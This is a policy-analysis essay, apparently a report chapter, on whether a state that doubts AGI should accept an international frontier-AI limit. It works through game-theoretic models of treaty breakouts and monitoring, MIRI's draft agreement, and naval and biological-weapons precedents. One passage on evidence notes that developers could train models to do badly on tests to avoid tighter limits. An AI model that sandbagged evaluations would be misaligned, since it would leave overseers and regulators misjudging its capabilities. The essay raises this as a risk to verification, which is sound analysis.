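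None of these figures is a forecast. Gan's paper dates from November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the share of progress that comes from copying so that the model fit them. He used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says that he checked all its output. The direction of the results deserves more trust than the numbers. In the model, a follower takes longer to catch a halted leader when it depends on copying, and less time as its compute grows.

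### A treaty that also freezes capacity

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes well beyond a cap. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is low enough that the ten thousand chips in the earlier example of a training cap would reach it in about three days. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly four times as many operations as the ceiling allows.

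The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The signatories would trace chips already sold and track new ones as they were made, to stop anyone smuggling them out of the system. The monitored chips would still exist, so a state that controlled its own sites could in principle use them for frontier work again if the agreement collapsed.

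Know-how would be harder to preserve. The draft bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, and it relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last for decades, long enough for most of a country's expertise to fade. In Gan's terms, such a ban suppresses both the follower's own research and most of what it could copy. It also suppresses the leader's research, so the gap need not widen. But if one side kept more of its expertise, for instance because it had more engineers in neighbouring fields outside the ban, it would have a head start when the ban ended.

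The draft would let the parties change its compute thresholds after it took effect. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. If a change needed the consent of both, a skeptic that changed its mind would have to persuade its rival to let it build AGI.

### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

A state has accepted inferiority by treaty before. Of the precedents Finke gives for an AI agreement, the Washington Naval Treaty is the closest to one that sets a fixed ratio between the parties. In 1921 Japan was building towards a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and was spending about a third of its national budget on the navy. At a conference in Washington that November, the United States proposed that the main naval powers scrap many of their largest warships and fix the relative size of what remained.

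The treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio among the first three was 5:5:3. Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, because they considered 70% the minimum needed to win a defensive war in the western Pacific.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of Japan's delegation, accepted the 60% ratio. He judged that American industry could outbuild Japan in any open race, and that refusing would therefore leave Japan with a smaller share and ruined finances. In return, the United States promised under Article XIX not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. This left Japan weaker overall but strong close to home. His chief naval adviser, Katō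 Kanji, thought the ratio dangerous and humiliating, and opponents of the treaty later dominated the navy.

The treaty fixed the gap in capital ships more firmly than it limited the capacity to build warships. It imposed a ten-year halt on new battleships, with a few exceptions, but set no limit on the number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. Japan's shipyards kept building cruisers and converted two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and Japan gave the required two years' notice to end it in December 1934. Katō Tomosaburō's judgement about industry was borne out in July 1940, when Congress authorised some 1.3 million tons of new warships of all kinds, more than four times Japan's old allowance for capital ships.

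So a ratio that looks like lock-in can be the best position open to a weaker state, if a race would have left it worse off. But the comparison fails in two ways. First, Japan's leaders knew what battleships were for, so they bargained hard over bases when they gave up tonnage, while a state that doubts AGI may see nothing worth bargaining for. Second, AI that speeds up AI research helps build its successor, unlike a battleship, so a state that agreed to three-fifths of its rival's compute might end up with much less than three-fifths of its rival's power.

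### If the skeptic is ahead

A skeptic that is ahead has the opposite worry. A shared ceiling above the follower's current level would let the follower catch up, so the leader would lose its lead even if both sides complied. A pause would preserve the lead. On the payoff table's values, a leader that could win 60% of control would regret the ceiling if AGI turned out to be decisive and safe. It would get 10.8 from a ceiling that cut its share to 50%, compared with 12.2 from a race and 12.8 from a pause that preserved its share.

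Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their draft that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The agreement would leave the better American models in use, but much of a lead's value is the head start it gives on the next generation of systems, which the draft would forbid. They also expect models trained at the ceiling to be more capable by the time any such agreement begins, so a trailing country might be able to match today's best models without breaking the rules.

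The leader can't count on the gap to protect it for long, either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, half of Gan's figure. A government that thinks AGI unimportant may be content to lose such a lead, but under an equal ceiling the loss is permanent unless the leader can later pull away again.

### How bad would second place be?

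Coming second matters much less if AGI is not decisive. CNAS describes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and the political effects that follow. Not all of these would hurt the state in second place, or at least not equally.

If the rival's economy grows faster, the second state becomes relatively poorer but may still gain from trade, and new factories and power stations take years to build. Influence over information threatens a country with open media more than one that already controls its networks. Military capabilities are the most worrying, since a rival could use them before the second state had time to adapt. Losing control of the system could weaken the state that built it, and perhaps everyone else. The first state to adopt AGI could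 also be the first to face its political effects, if many of its people lose their jobs. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a state that comes second can still catch up.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the others. They think the size of its lead may matter more than whether it reaches some level of capability that beats everything below it, which is what people who expect domination tend to imagine. On a made-up scale of capability, a state at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is also hard to keep. A follower can train its models on the outputs of the leader's, and a capable state can probably steal the leader's models, because AI companies are thought to be at only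 the second or third of five levels of security. As a last resort, a state that feared subjugation could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. These are serious obstacles to domination, but coming second would still be alarming if states relied on bombing each other's data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the question is open, because AI could accelerate AI research and turn a small lead into a large one. The case for a decisive advantage rests mainly on that possibility. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes how the first nation to automate AI research could gain an expanding lead in both offence and defence. In Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that robots would then spread the acceleration to the whole economy. He argued that the leader's output would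 far outgrow that of the countries behind it within a decade at most, and that the leader could build billions of drones. He allowed that unknown frictions could slow this.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two economies to test how easily a temporary lead becomes permanent. Better AI leads to wider use, which yields data that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. These gains are counteracted as the follower copies the leader and the leader's markets fill up. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which the leader began with an advantage lasting between three months and two years. After 20 years, the two economies were converging in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap was widening, but the leader was on average only about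 30% richer.

Half of the runs reached a hundredfold gap largely because of what Sytsma assumed. Of those 2,024 runs, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, meaning that a lead in AI made itself grow. He drew the strength of this effect evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so roughly five runs in eight contained an explosion from the start. That implies that nearly four in five runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about one in 20 of those without one. Sytsma says that he chose speculative ranges to explore possibilities, and that the model leaves out loss of control and assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour. His results show that a hundredfold gap in the model depends heavily on whether AI can accelerate its own development, but they give no probability that AGI will be decisive.

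A frontier limit that both sides keep should hold back such an explosion while it lasts. The leader could still deploy the models it already has and spend the income on chips, and in Sytsma's model that loop can occasionally produce a hundredfold gap without any explosion. The loop would be weaker under a limit, because the leader could not freely use what it learned from deployment to build stronger models. The period after a pause is more dangerous. If Gan's equations are even roughly right, a follower that was close behind when the pause began could be very far behind a few months after it ended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think domination would require a gap of that size.

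A state in second place might still survive if it kept a reliable nuclear deterrent. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of expert papers, considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to prepare for either outcome of the race by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A trailing state could do the same, even under an ordinary cap or pause on frontier training, but it would have to start paying for those defences while still doubting it would need them.

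## How could the rival exploit the agreement?

In the regret calculations, nearly all the danger in signing came from cases where the believer cheats and the skeptic fails to respond in time. The believer can also gain at the skeptic's expense without breaking any rule, by shaping the terms in its own favor and then refusing to change them once AGI turns out to matter.

### Deterring a secret breakout

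A breakout is an advance past the agreed limit, usually secret at first. The believer might train a prohibited model in an undeclared data centre, or use declared chips and lie about what those chips are used for. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as an open research question how governments could make sure that nobody uses known chips to violate a halt.

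Gan models the problem as a game in which both countries pay for monitoring, then each decides whether to comply. If one of them secretly advances, monitoring produces public proof at random times, averaging m findings a month. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window, w, which is the time a state has to detect a breakout and answer it before the advantage is lost. The chance of at least one finding in that time is 1 − e^(−mw), or about 45% with 0.05 findings a month and a 12-month window.

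If a finding arrives in time, the honest country resumes development and both get the payoff from a race, R. If none does, the cheat gets the payoff from an unanswered breakout, T. Compliance by both sides would have given it C. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of a timely finding is at least (T − C) / (T − R). In Gan's example, where control is worth 4, C is 2.5, T is 3.2 and R is 1.0, so a 32% chance is enough. Solving for m gives the deterrence condition:

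m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)].

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. In the example, ξ is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

The countries must also be willing to pay for this. Each pays η per unit of m and will refuse the agreement if the total is more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The most m it will fund is therefore (C − R) / η. Gan sets η at 27, which gives 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. That is more than the 0.032 required, so the agreement can work. He chose this value of η for illustration, so the comparisons between states matter more than the exact figures.

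Even monitoring that would deter a rational rival from cheating offers weak protection if the rival cheats anyway. At 0.032 findings a month, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country in the example would fund.

### Why a skeptic makes a poor enforcer

In Gan's game, both countries have the same stakes. The table below applies his formulas to the three worlds used earlier to calculate regret, and includes his own example for comparison. Each row assumes the state is certain it is in that world. The last column compares the state's payoff from resuming development after it catches its rival cheating with its payoff from staying paused. The results extend his game and are not his findings.

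| What the state believes | Most monitoring it will fund | Chance of being caught that deters it | Monitoring that deters it, 12-month window | Resume or stay paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI marginal (the skeptic) | 0.022 | none needed | none needed | 0.45 or 0.80 |
| Control worth 4 | 0.056 | 32% | 0.032 | 1.0 or 0.6 |
| Decisive and dangerous, control worth 20 | 0.144 | 62% | 0.080 | 5.8 or 0.6 |
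| Decisive and safe, control worth 20 | 0.022 | 94% | 0.234 | 10.2 or 0.8 |

The skeptic has no wish to cheat, because it would lose more from a breakout than the extra control is worth. All the monitoring is therefore there to watch the believer, and the skeptic won't fund enough of it. The skeptic gains only 0.6 from a kept agreement, so it funds only enough monitoring to produce 0.022 findings a month, which gives it a 23% chance of catching a breakout within a year. At that rate, the window would have to be 17 months long to deter a believer that values control at 4, and 43 months long to deter one that values it at 20.

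The believer could cover part of the skeptic's monitoring costs. In the dangerous world, adequate monitoring costs the two states a total of 4.3, and their combined gains from cooperating are 4.5. A deal is therefore barely possible, but the believer would spend almost all of its gain on being inspected. In the safe world, no way of splitting the costs would work. A believer that thinks AGI is both decisive and safe gains little from mutual restraint and a great deal from cheating, so its willingness to sign should make the skeptic suspicious.

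Money is the smaller problem. On the skeptic's beliefs, resuming development after it catches the believer pays 0.45 and staying paused pays 0.80, so it would leave the breakout unanswered. A believer that knows this has nothing to fear from inspectors, and no amount of monitoring will deter it. Gan shows that a threat to resume is credible only if

(1 − p2)χZ > (c − d) + (p2 − p1)Y.

The left side is the value of the control the state would recover by racing, allowing for the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else the state values. With the risks in Gan's example, the condition holds only if Z, the value of control, exceeds about 2.7. Even with no risk of catastrophe, Z must exceed 1.2, and the skeptic puts it at 0.5.

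Great fear of AGI, like doubt about it, can undermine a state's threat to resume racing if its rival breaks out. When Gan replaces the risks in his example with those of his grimmer scenario, the leader would also rather stay paused than race in response to a breakout. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable. A reliable enforcer has to believe that AGI is worth racing for and that the race is not too dangerous, and few skeptics will believe AGI is worth racing for.

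Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack a rival's AI program. But the same attitude would also make a skeptical state slow to respond to a breakout.

The game is too pessimistic in allowing only one punishment, since a skeptic that won't race might still impose tariffs or publicise the violation. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, but adds that a reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep trading, which is uncertain. A believer that expects AGI to settle its major conflicts may care little what its rivals think of it afterwards. Finke also describes proposals under which each signatory would hold keys to the others' AI hardware and could halt their AI development by withholding the keys. This would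 suit a skeptic well, since withholding a key takes far fewer resources than racing, but Finke does not assume that the necessary hardware will exist.

### Would catching the rival change the skeptic's mind?

A skeptical government that discovers a rival's secret AI program learns that the rival thought AGI was worth spending heavily and breaking a treaty for. That may be enough to make the government respond, even if it still doubts AGI. If it thinks it is in either the marginal world or the dangerous one, resuming development is the better choice once it puts the chance of the dangerous world above 6.3%.

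Suppose the skeptic puts the chance that AGI is decisive at 5%, and expects the believer to cheat half the time if AGI is decisive and a tenth of the time if it is marginal. Catching the believer cheating would raise the skeptic's estimate to 21%, and it would resume development. With the same cheating rates, even a skeptic that started at 1.4% would resume. The threat to resume is therefore credible for all but the most committed doubters.

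The argument depends on whether the believer knows something that the skeptic does not. If the believer cheats only because it is convinced, it would cheat just as often in the marginal world. The skeptic would then learn nothing about AGI from catching it and would keep its estimate at 5%. Officials who have spent years calling AGI hype would have a reason to favor this interpretation.

Deterrence also requires the believer to foresee that the skeptic will change its mind. If the skeptic's leaders keep saying in public that AGI is a fantasy, the believer may bet that they will dismiss a violation too. The skeptic would also change its mind too late to fund the inspections. To fund 0.080 findings a month from the start without help, it would have to put the chance of the dangerous world at about 47% when it signed, which is too high for a state that doubts AGI.

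### The window shrinks during a pause

During a pause, the time a follower needs to catch up shrinks, and so does the time available to respond if it breaks out of the agreement. Deterrence then requires more monitoring, and by month 18.9 in Gan's example, that monitoring costs more than the two countries will pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both sides also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 because compliance is worth more.

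The agreement also ends sooner if the honest country is slow to restart its program. A two-month delay moves the end from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by nearly three-quarters before the skeptic would fund enough of it to deter a believer that values control at 20, even on the first day.

The dates also depend on which side cheats. In Gan's model, a follower that breaks out still finishes second, so its cheating matters only if it can use a temporary lead. A leader that cheats is already ahead, and Gan assumes the other side has a fixed 12-month window to respond. In a variant where that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, it falls to 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. A skeptical state that trails may therefore have less time to respond than the main example implies and face a rival that is harder to overtake.

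### Exploiting the agreement within its rules

A believer that follows AI closely will know which details of a limit matter. If it is especially good at improving models after their initial training, it can propose a cap that counts only initial training. A developer could then use 10^26 operations on initial training and another 10^26 on further training, but report only the first 10^26. A cap on training also leaves a country free to run as many copies of its models as its chips allow, which favours the side with more chips. Exemptions for safety research or national defence could permit work that closely resembles what the agreement prohibits. The skeptic's AI companies would probably notice such terms, but a government that thinks the subject unimportant may not listen to them.

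The believer could also exploit inspections. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Inspectors who check data centres also learn where the centres are and how well they are protected. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so it doesn't include this danger.

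The believer may also obtain concessions in exchange for much less than they turn out to be worth. Suppose it asks for terms that cut the skeptic's share of control from 50% to 40%. Those ten percentage points are worth 0.05 to the skeptic in the marginal world, but 1.8, or 36 times as much, in the dangerous world if both sides keep the agreement. A skeptic that gave them up for something worth 0.1 would think it had received twice their value.

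Doubt about AGI lowers the minimum a skeptic will accept in return for limits, but it need not reduce what the skeptic gets. Someone who dislikes a painting can still charge a lot for it if a collector badly wants it. A skeptic that studies what the believer is willing to offer could win large concessions, and if its doubt proved right, it would have given up very little for them. The risk is that its negotiators judge each offer by their own view of AGI and stop bargaining too soon.

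The believer could make much of its gain while both sides comply, by selling access to existing models and spending the income on chips. It has reason to build far more data centres than it needs now, because it expects to use them when the limit ends. If the believer's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, and the skeptic's doubled only once a year because it saw no use for more, after three years the believer would have 64 times its original compute and the skeptic eight times. Research capacity in the model grows with the square root of compute, so the believer's would grow eightfold and the skeptic's less than threefold. The believer could use this lead in a lawful restart or a breakout. Finke sees a similar problem with fixed expiry dates, since developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to speed up.

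When the skeptic realises what it has given up, it will want to reopen the terms, and the believer may refuse. Finke warns that an actor may spend resources to keep an agreement in place even after safe and beneficial AI development becomes possible. A believer with a favourable share would have an obvious motive to do this.

Whether the skeptic could force a renegotiation depends on how dangerous AGI is. Suppose the skeptic accepted 40% of control but could still win 50% in a race. In the dangerous world, the agreement gives it 7.9 and a race gives it 5.8, so its threat to leave would not be credible. In the safe world, the agreement gives it 8.8 and a race gives it 10.2, so it would gain by leaving. The believer would fall from 12.8 to 10.2, which gives it a good reason to offer better terms. If the skeptic's program has decayed too far for it to race, it has little leverage in either world.

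### Why the believer can't promise to be generous later

The believer could promise never to use a future advantage against the skeptic. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why such promises fail. War is costly, so there is usually a bargain that both sides would prefer. But a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, because nobody will be able to enforce the promise. Its rival may therefore choose to fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

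Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 from the damage of a conflict. Today the skeptic could expect to win 50 in a conflict, or 40 after subtracting its losses, so the believer has to offer at least 40 to keep the peace. If AGI later cut the skeptic's expected winnings to 10, a conflict would leave it with nothing, and the believer would no longer need to offer anything. The believer might sincerely promise today to keep giving 40, but it would later have to give up 40 to keep that promise and would lose nothing by breaking it.

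One answer is for the rising state to compensate the weaker state in advance. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed why this sometimes fails. The rising state can hand over only so much now, and if the coming shift in power is large and fast enough, that won't make up for what the weaker state stands to lose. The weaker state then does better to act before the shift. In the case of a frontier limit, that would mean refusing to sign and racing instead.

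A state that expects to decline will demand large concessions or refuse the deal. The skeptic doesn't expect to decline, so it may accept terms that a better-informed state would reject, and discover the commitment problem only after the believer has become stronger. The shift in power may also be hard to see. In Gan's model, which he contrasts with Powell's on this point, the visible gap in capability stays the same during a pause while the capacity for a breakout keeps growing.

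Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help states make binding commitments. That would ease the problem only after AGI existed, and the skeptical state would need the stronger side to agree to be bound.

### The biological weapons precedent

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program. A six-month government review had concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. It was giving up weapons it claimed not to need, much as a state that doubts AGI would be giving up frontier AI. The claim may have been partly tactical. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to persuade other countries that these weapons had little military use, even though secret American trials had shown that they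 could kill on a mass scale.

In July 1969, before Nixon's announcement, Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. Its draft covered research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions from the text that became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. A state that sees little at stake has little reason to insist on inspections, which fits the skeptic's small monitoring budget. Verification was also difficult because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons.

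The Soviet Union began a "massive expansion" of its biological weapons program as it signed the convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the new program used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons than natural strains. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which the Soviet government set up in 1973. Biopreparat had some forty research and production facilities and passed for a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*.

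Western governments got their first detailed account of the program only in October 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992. One detection in about 16 years works out to roughly 0.005 a month, less than a quarter of the rate that even the skeptic would fund in the monitoring game. A single case can't establish a general rate, and this treaty had no inspectors, but the case shows how long a large program can stay hidden.

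The deception left the United States exposed for nearly two decades to weapons whose scale and sophistication it did not know, so it could not prepare well against them. The United States gave up little under the convention itself, because Nixon had already ended the American program and did not want it back. The Soviet weapons also did not give Moscow a decisive advantage. The United States kept its nuclear arsenal, which could deter a biological attack as well as a nuclear one. Germ weapons act slowly and unpredictably, and can spread back to the side that uses them. A secret arsenal is also of little use for extracting concessions, because the other government doesn't know there is a threat.

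The Soviet case suggests that a state may cheat for reasons other than a correct belief that the technology is decisive. Zilinskas traces the Soviet decision partly to biologists who had fallen behind the West and "played the military card" to bring genetic engineering into their field. American officials would have been wrong if they had uncovered the program in 1975 and concluded that germ weapons must be decisive after all. A skeptic that catches a secret AI program should be just as careful about inferring that the rival is right about AGI.

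Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that, according to two historians of the program, Moscow appears to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because it falsely believed that the United States was doing the same. American intelligence may have encouraged that belief by spreading false stories about a secret program. A state that believes in AGI could make the same mistake without being fed such stories. If it thinks AGI would obviously be decisive, it may not believe that the skeptic's doubt is sincere, and it may suspect a hidden program and cheat to protect itself.

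In a rival's hands, AGI would be more dangerous than germ weapons if it could neutralise the nuclear arsenal that kept the United States safe. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences able to stop every missile. They also cite Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a skeptic with a secure arsenal could survive a rival's successful breakout much as the United States survived the Soviet breakout on germ weapons, though it might still lose a great deal of wealth and influence.

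## Could the skeptic change its mind and catch up in time?

A skeptic that turns out to be wrong about AGI has to recognise the mistake, decide to act, leave the agreement, build a data centre and train a model. If this takes longer than the believer needs to secure a decisive advantage, the skeptic can't catch up, even if the treaty lets it withdraw.

### Adding up the months

Construction is the easiest step to measure. Citing Epoch AI, Finke says the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site, which would use as much power as about a million American homes, would take 12. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt. The low end matches xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site, so 12 months is optimistic even for an American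 company with plenty of chips.

Nobody has comparable measurements for the political steps. The sums below assume that the skeptic takes three months to decide and three months to train a model. They also assume the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, during which the skeptic can already build.

The deadline comes from Gan's model, in which the leader needs 18 months at full speed to get through the most dangerous period of development. He took that figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers it only as an example and says the project is highly uncertain about the pace. Gan also tests a 36-month version. He reports that the project's published forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

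On Gan's scale of capability, the leader takes about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway and three to cover the rest, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Under his equations, the leader in the 36-month version gets halfway at about month 32.

Suppose the believer starts at month 0, and the skeptic recognises its mistake once the believer has covered a tenth of the distance.

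| Step completed | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic recognises its mistake | month 6 | month 16.5 |
| Decides to act | month 9 | month 19.5 |
| Leaves the agreement and builds a gigawatt site | month 21 | month 31.5 |
| Trains its first new frontier model | month 24 | month 34.5 |
| Believer finishes | month 18 | month 36 |

In the fast case, the skeptic is six months late. Even if it had understood on the first day, it would have had its model in month 18, just as the believer finished. In the slow case, it has six weeks to spare, but by then the believer has covered 73% of the distance, and the skeptic's first model may only match what the believer had at the start. The skeptic must therefore beat the deadline to catch up, but beating it doesn't guarantee that it will.

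If the skeptic could build a large enough site in four months, it would have its model in month 16 of the fast case or month 26.5 of the slow one. By then the believer would have covered 60% of the distance in the fast case but only 27% in the slow one. A skeptic that builds quickly while its rival advances slowly has a reasonable chance of catching up in time, especially if it can copy some of the rival's work.

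These sums assume that the believer breaks out at the start of the agreement. If it waits, it needs less time, because its compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan's equations imply that a program that would have taken Δ months at the start takes τ months if it begins after d months of pause:

τ = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) e^(−γd)]

Here γ is the growth rate of research capacity, and in his example capacity doubles every year. An 18-month program would take 11.2 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. After two years of pause, the believer would cover the first tenth of the distance in under two months, so the skeptic would have its evidence sooner. But even if the skeptic had all the chips it needed and could leave the agreement without notice, it would need another six months to decide and train, which would be too late.

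### What would count as evidence?

A government that doubts AGI is near could watch for the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" milestone. AI reaches it when AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The project's members give median dates between 2027 and 2030. This test measures how much companies depend on AI, which is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. No company will run the test, but a government could ask how much research slows when engineers work without AI.

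The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree AI has reached this milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. A developer could also try to avoid tighter limits by training its models to do badly on tests. The project thinks testers could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks. But they would need access to the models, which a believer with a secret program would not give them.

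Evidence that AGI is decisive would take longer to appear. Either a sustained jump in productivity among firms using the new systems or repeated wins by AI-assisted forces in war games would count. If such evidence appeared only when the believer was halfway, the skeptic would recognise its mistake in month 15 of the fast case, with three months left, or in month 32 of the slow case, with four months left. A state that accepts AGI may be near but doubts it matters could therefore be the slowest to react.

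China is the best recent example of a government that may have revised its view after a visible result. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the Jamestown Foundation describes it as the first Chinese model widely seen as a credible frontier breakthrough. Xi Jinping addressed the Politburo on AI that April, in what the foundation calls his first major intervention on the subject in nearly seven years. The State Council's AI+ plan followed in August. If R1 caused the change, China's leaders took three months to respond in words and seven to produce a national plan.

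The case is weaker than it looks, because the Jamestown Foundation infers the connection from timing and from its own disputed reading of the documents. R1 was also a success at home, so it would have shown Beijing that it could compete, rather than that a rival was about to win. Visible results can also strengthen doubt. In August 2025, David Sacks took the similar performance of the leading models as evidence against a rapid take-off.

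### Does a pause delay the evidence as well?

If both sides keep a full pause, nobody trains the models that would show whether the skeptic is right, so its doubt can last as long as the pause does. This does no harm if the pause also delays the danger.

A secret breakout ends that balance, because the believer learns what more capable systems can do while the skeptic sees only public models that have stopped improving. The skeptic's officials might even take several years without public progress as proof that AI had reached its limits, though the treaty would have caused the pause.

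An orderly end to the pause also leaves little time between the evidence and the danger. After a three-year pause in Gan's example, the leader needs only 3.6 months to finish. His equations imply that the leader takes about four weeks to cover the first tenth of the distance and less than four weeks to cover the second half. The AI Futures Project calls the computing power that builds up unused during an agreement "dry tinder", and considers the problem serious enough to include "mutually assured compute destruction" in its own plan for an international pause.

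A cap on training compute would give the skeptic more to observe than a full pause, because models below the cap would keep improving. A state that tested those models every few months could see how much progress came from ideas alone, and estimate how soon they might do what it had thought impossible.

The AI Futures Project also proposes a rule that might give a skeptic evidence before the danger arrives. Developers could use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They would probably release models to the public before using them internally, so a skeptic could see what a model could do before it sped up the development of the next one. The project thinks skeptics of rapid self-improvement might accept the rule because, on their view, it would change little. If it slowed progress a great deal, they would learn that they were wrong.

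Both sides would have to follow the rule. In Gan's simulations, when only the leader follows it, the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader late in development, when its systems are already dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. Auditors would also have to judge whether each use of AI counts as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do.

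### What is it worth to be able to choose later?

Option value, the economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives, is an argument for signing. A state that signs can still race later if it keeps the means to do so, whereas racing now helps create systems and methods that nobody can take back. But the option to race has no value if evidence that the state was wrong about AGI arrives too late for it to catch up.

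The payoffs used to calculate regret give a rough estimate of what a skeptic should pay to keep the option of responding to a breakout. If the believer breaks out in the world where AGI is decisive and dangerous, the skeptic gets 5.8 if it responds in time and 0.6 if it does not. If the skeptic puts the chance of that world at 5% and expects the believer to cheat half the time there, a guaranteed ability to respond is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 5.2, or 0.13, to a state that otherwise could not respond at all. A full frontier program costs 0.8 in the same example, so the skeptic should pay up to about a sixth of that. If it instead puts the 5% on the world where AGI is decisive and safe, the ability to respond is worth 0.235, or nearly a third of the cost of a full program.

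These amounts rise in proportion to the probability. At 20%, the ability to respond in the dangerous world would be worth 0.52, about two-thirds of the cost of a full program. A government that isn't sure of its 5% estimate should therefore spend more on the hedge than that estimate alone would justify.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulating AI domestically in the short term while building the ability to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. A skeptical state would be doing something similar if it accepted a limit and paid to stay able to do without it.

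### Staying ready to resume

Latent capacity is the chips, power, staff and know-how that would let a state resume frontier work quickly. Some of it costs little because it already has another use. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is probably used for something other than frontier AI. A state with a large civilian AI industry could redirect some of those chips in an emergency, but its companies and hospitals would lose services. Chips scattered over many small sites are also less useful for a single large training run.

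If the chips are already in place, the skeptic no longer has to build. In the fast case, it would have its new model in month 16 under a four-month notice period. If it could leave at once, it would have the model in month 12, when the believer has covered only about 30% of the distance. Once a state has the chips, the notice period delays it more than any physical obstacle does.

The state could hedge more cheaply by putting up the buildings and connecting the power but leaving out the chips. Epoch AI assumes by default that a site first operates 150 days after its roof is finished, so having the building ready would save more than half of a 12-month build. A working site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, so an empty one would cost roughly a third as much. It would be useful only if the state could get chips quickly once it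 ordered them.

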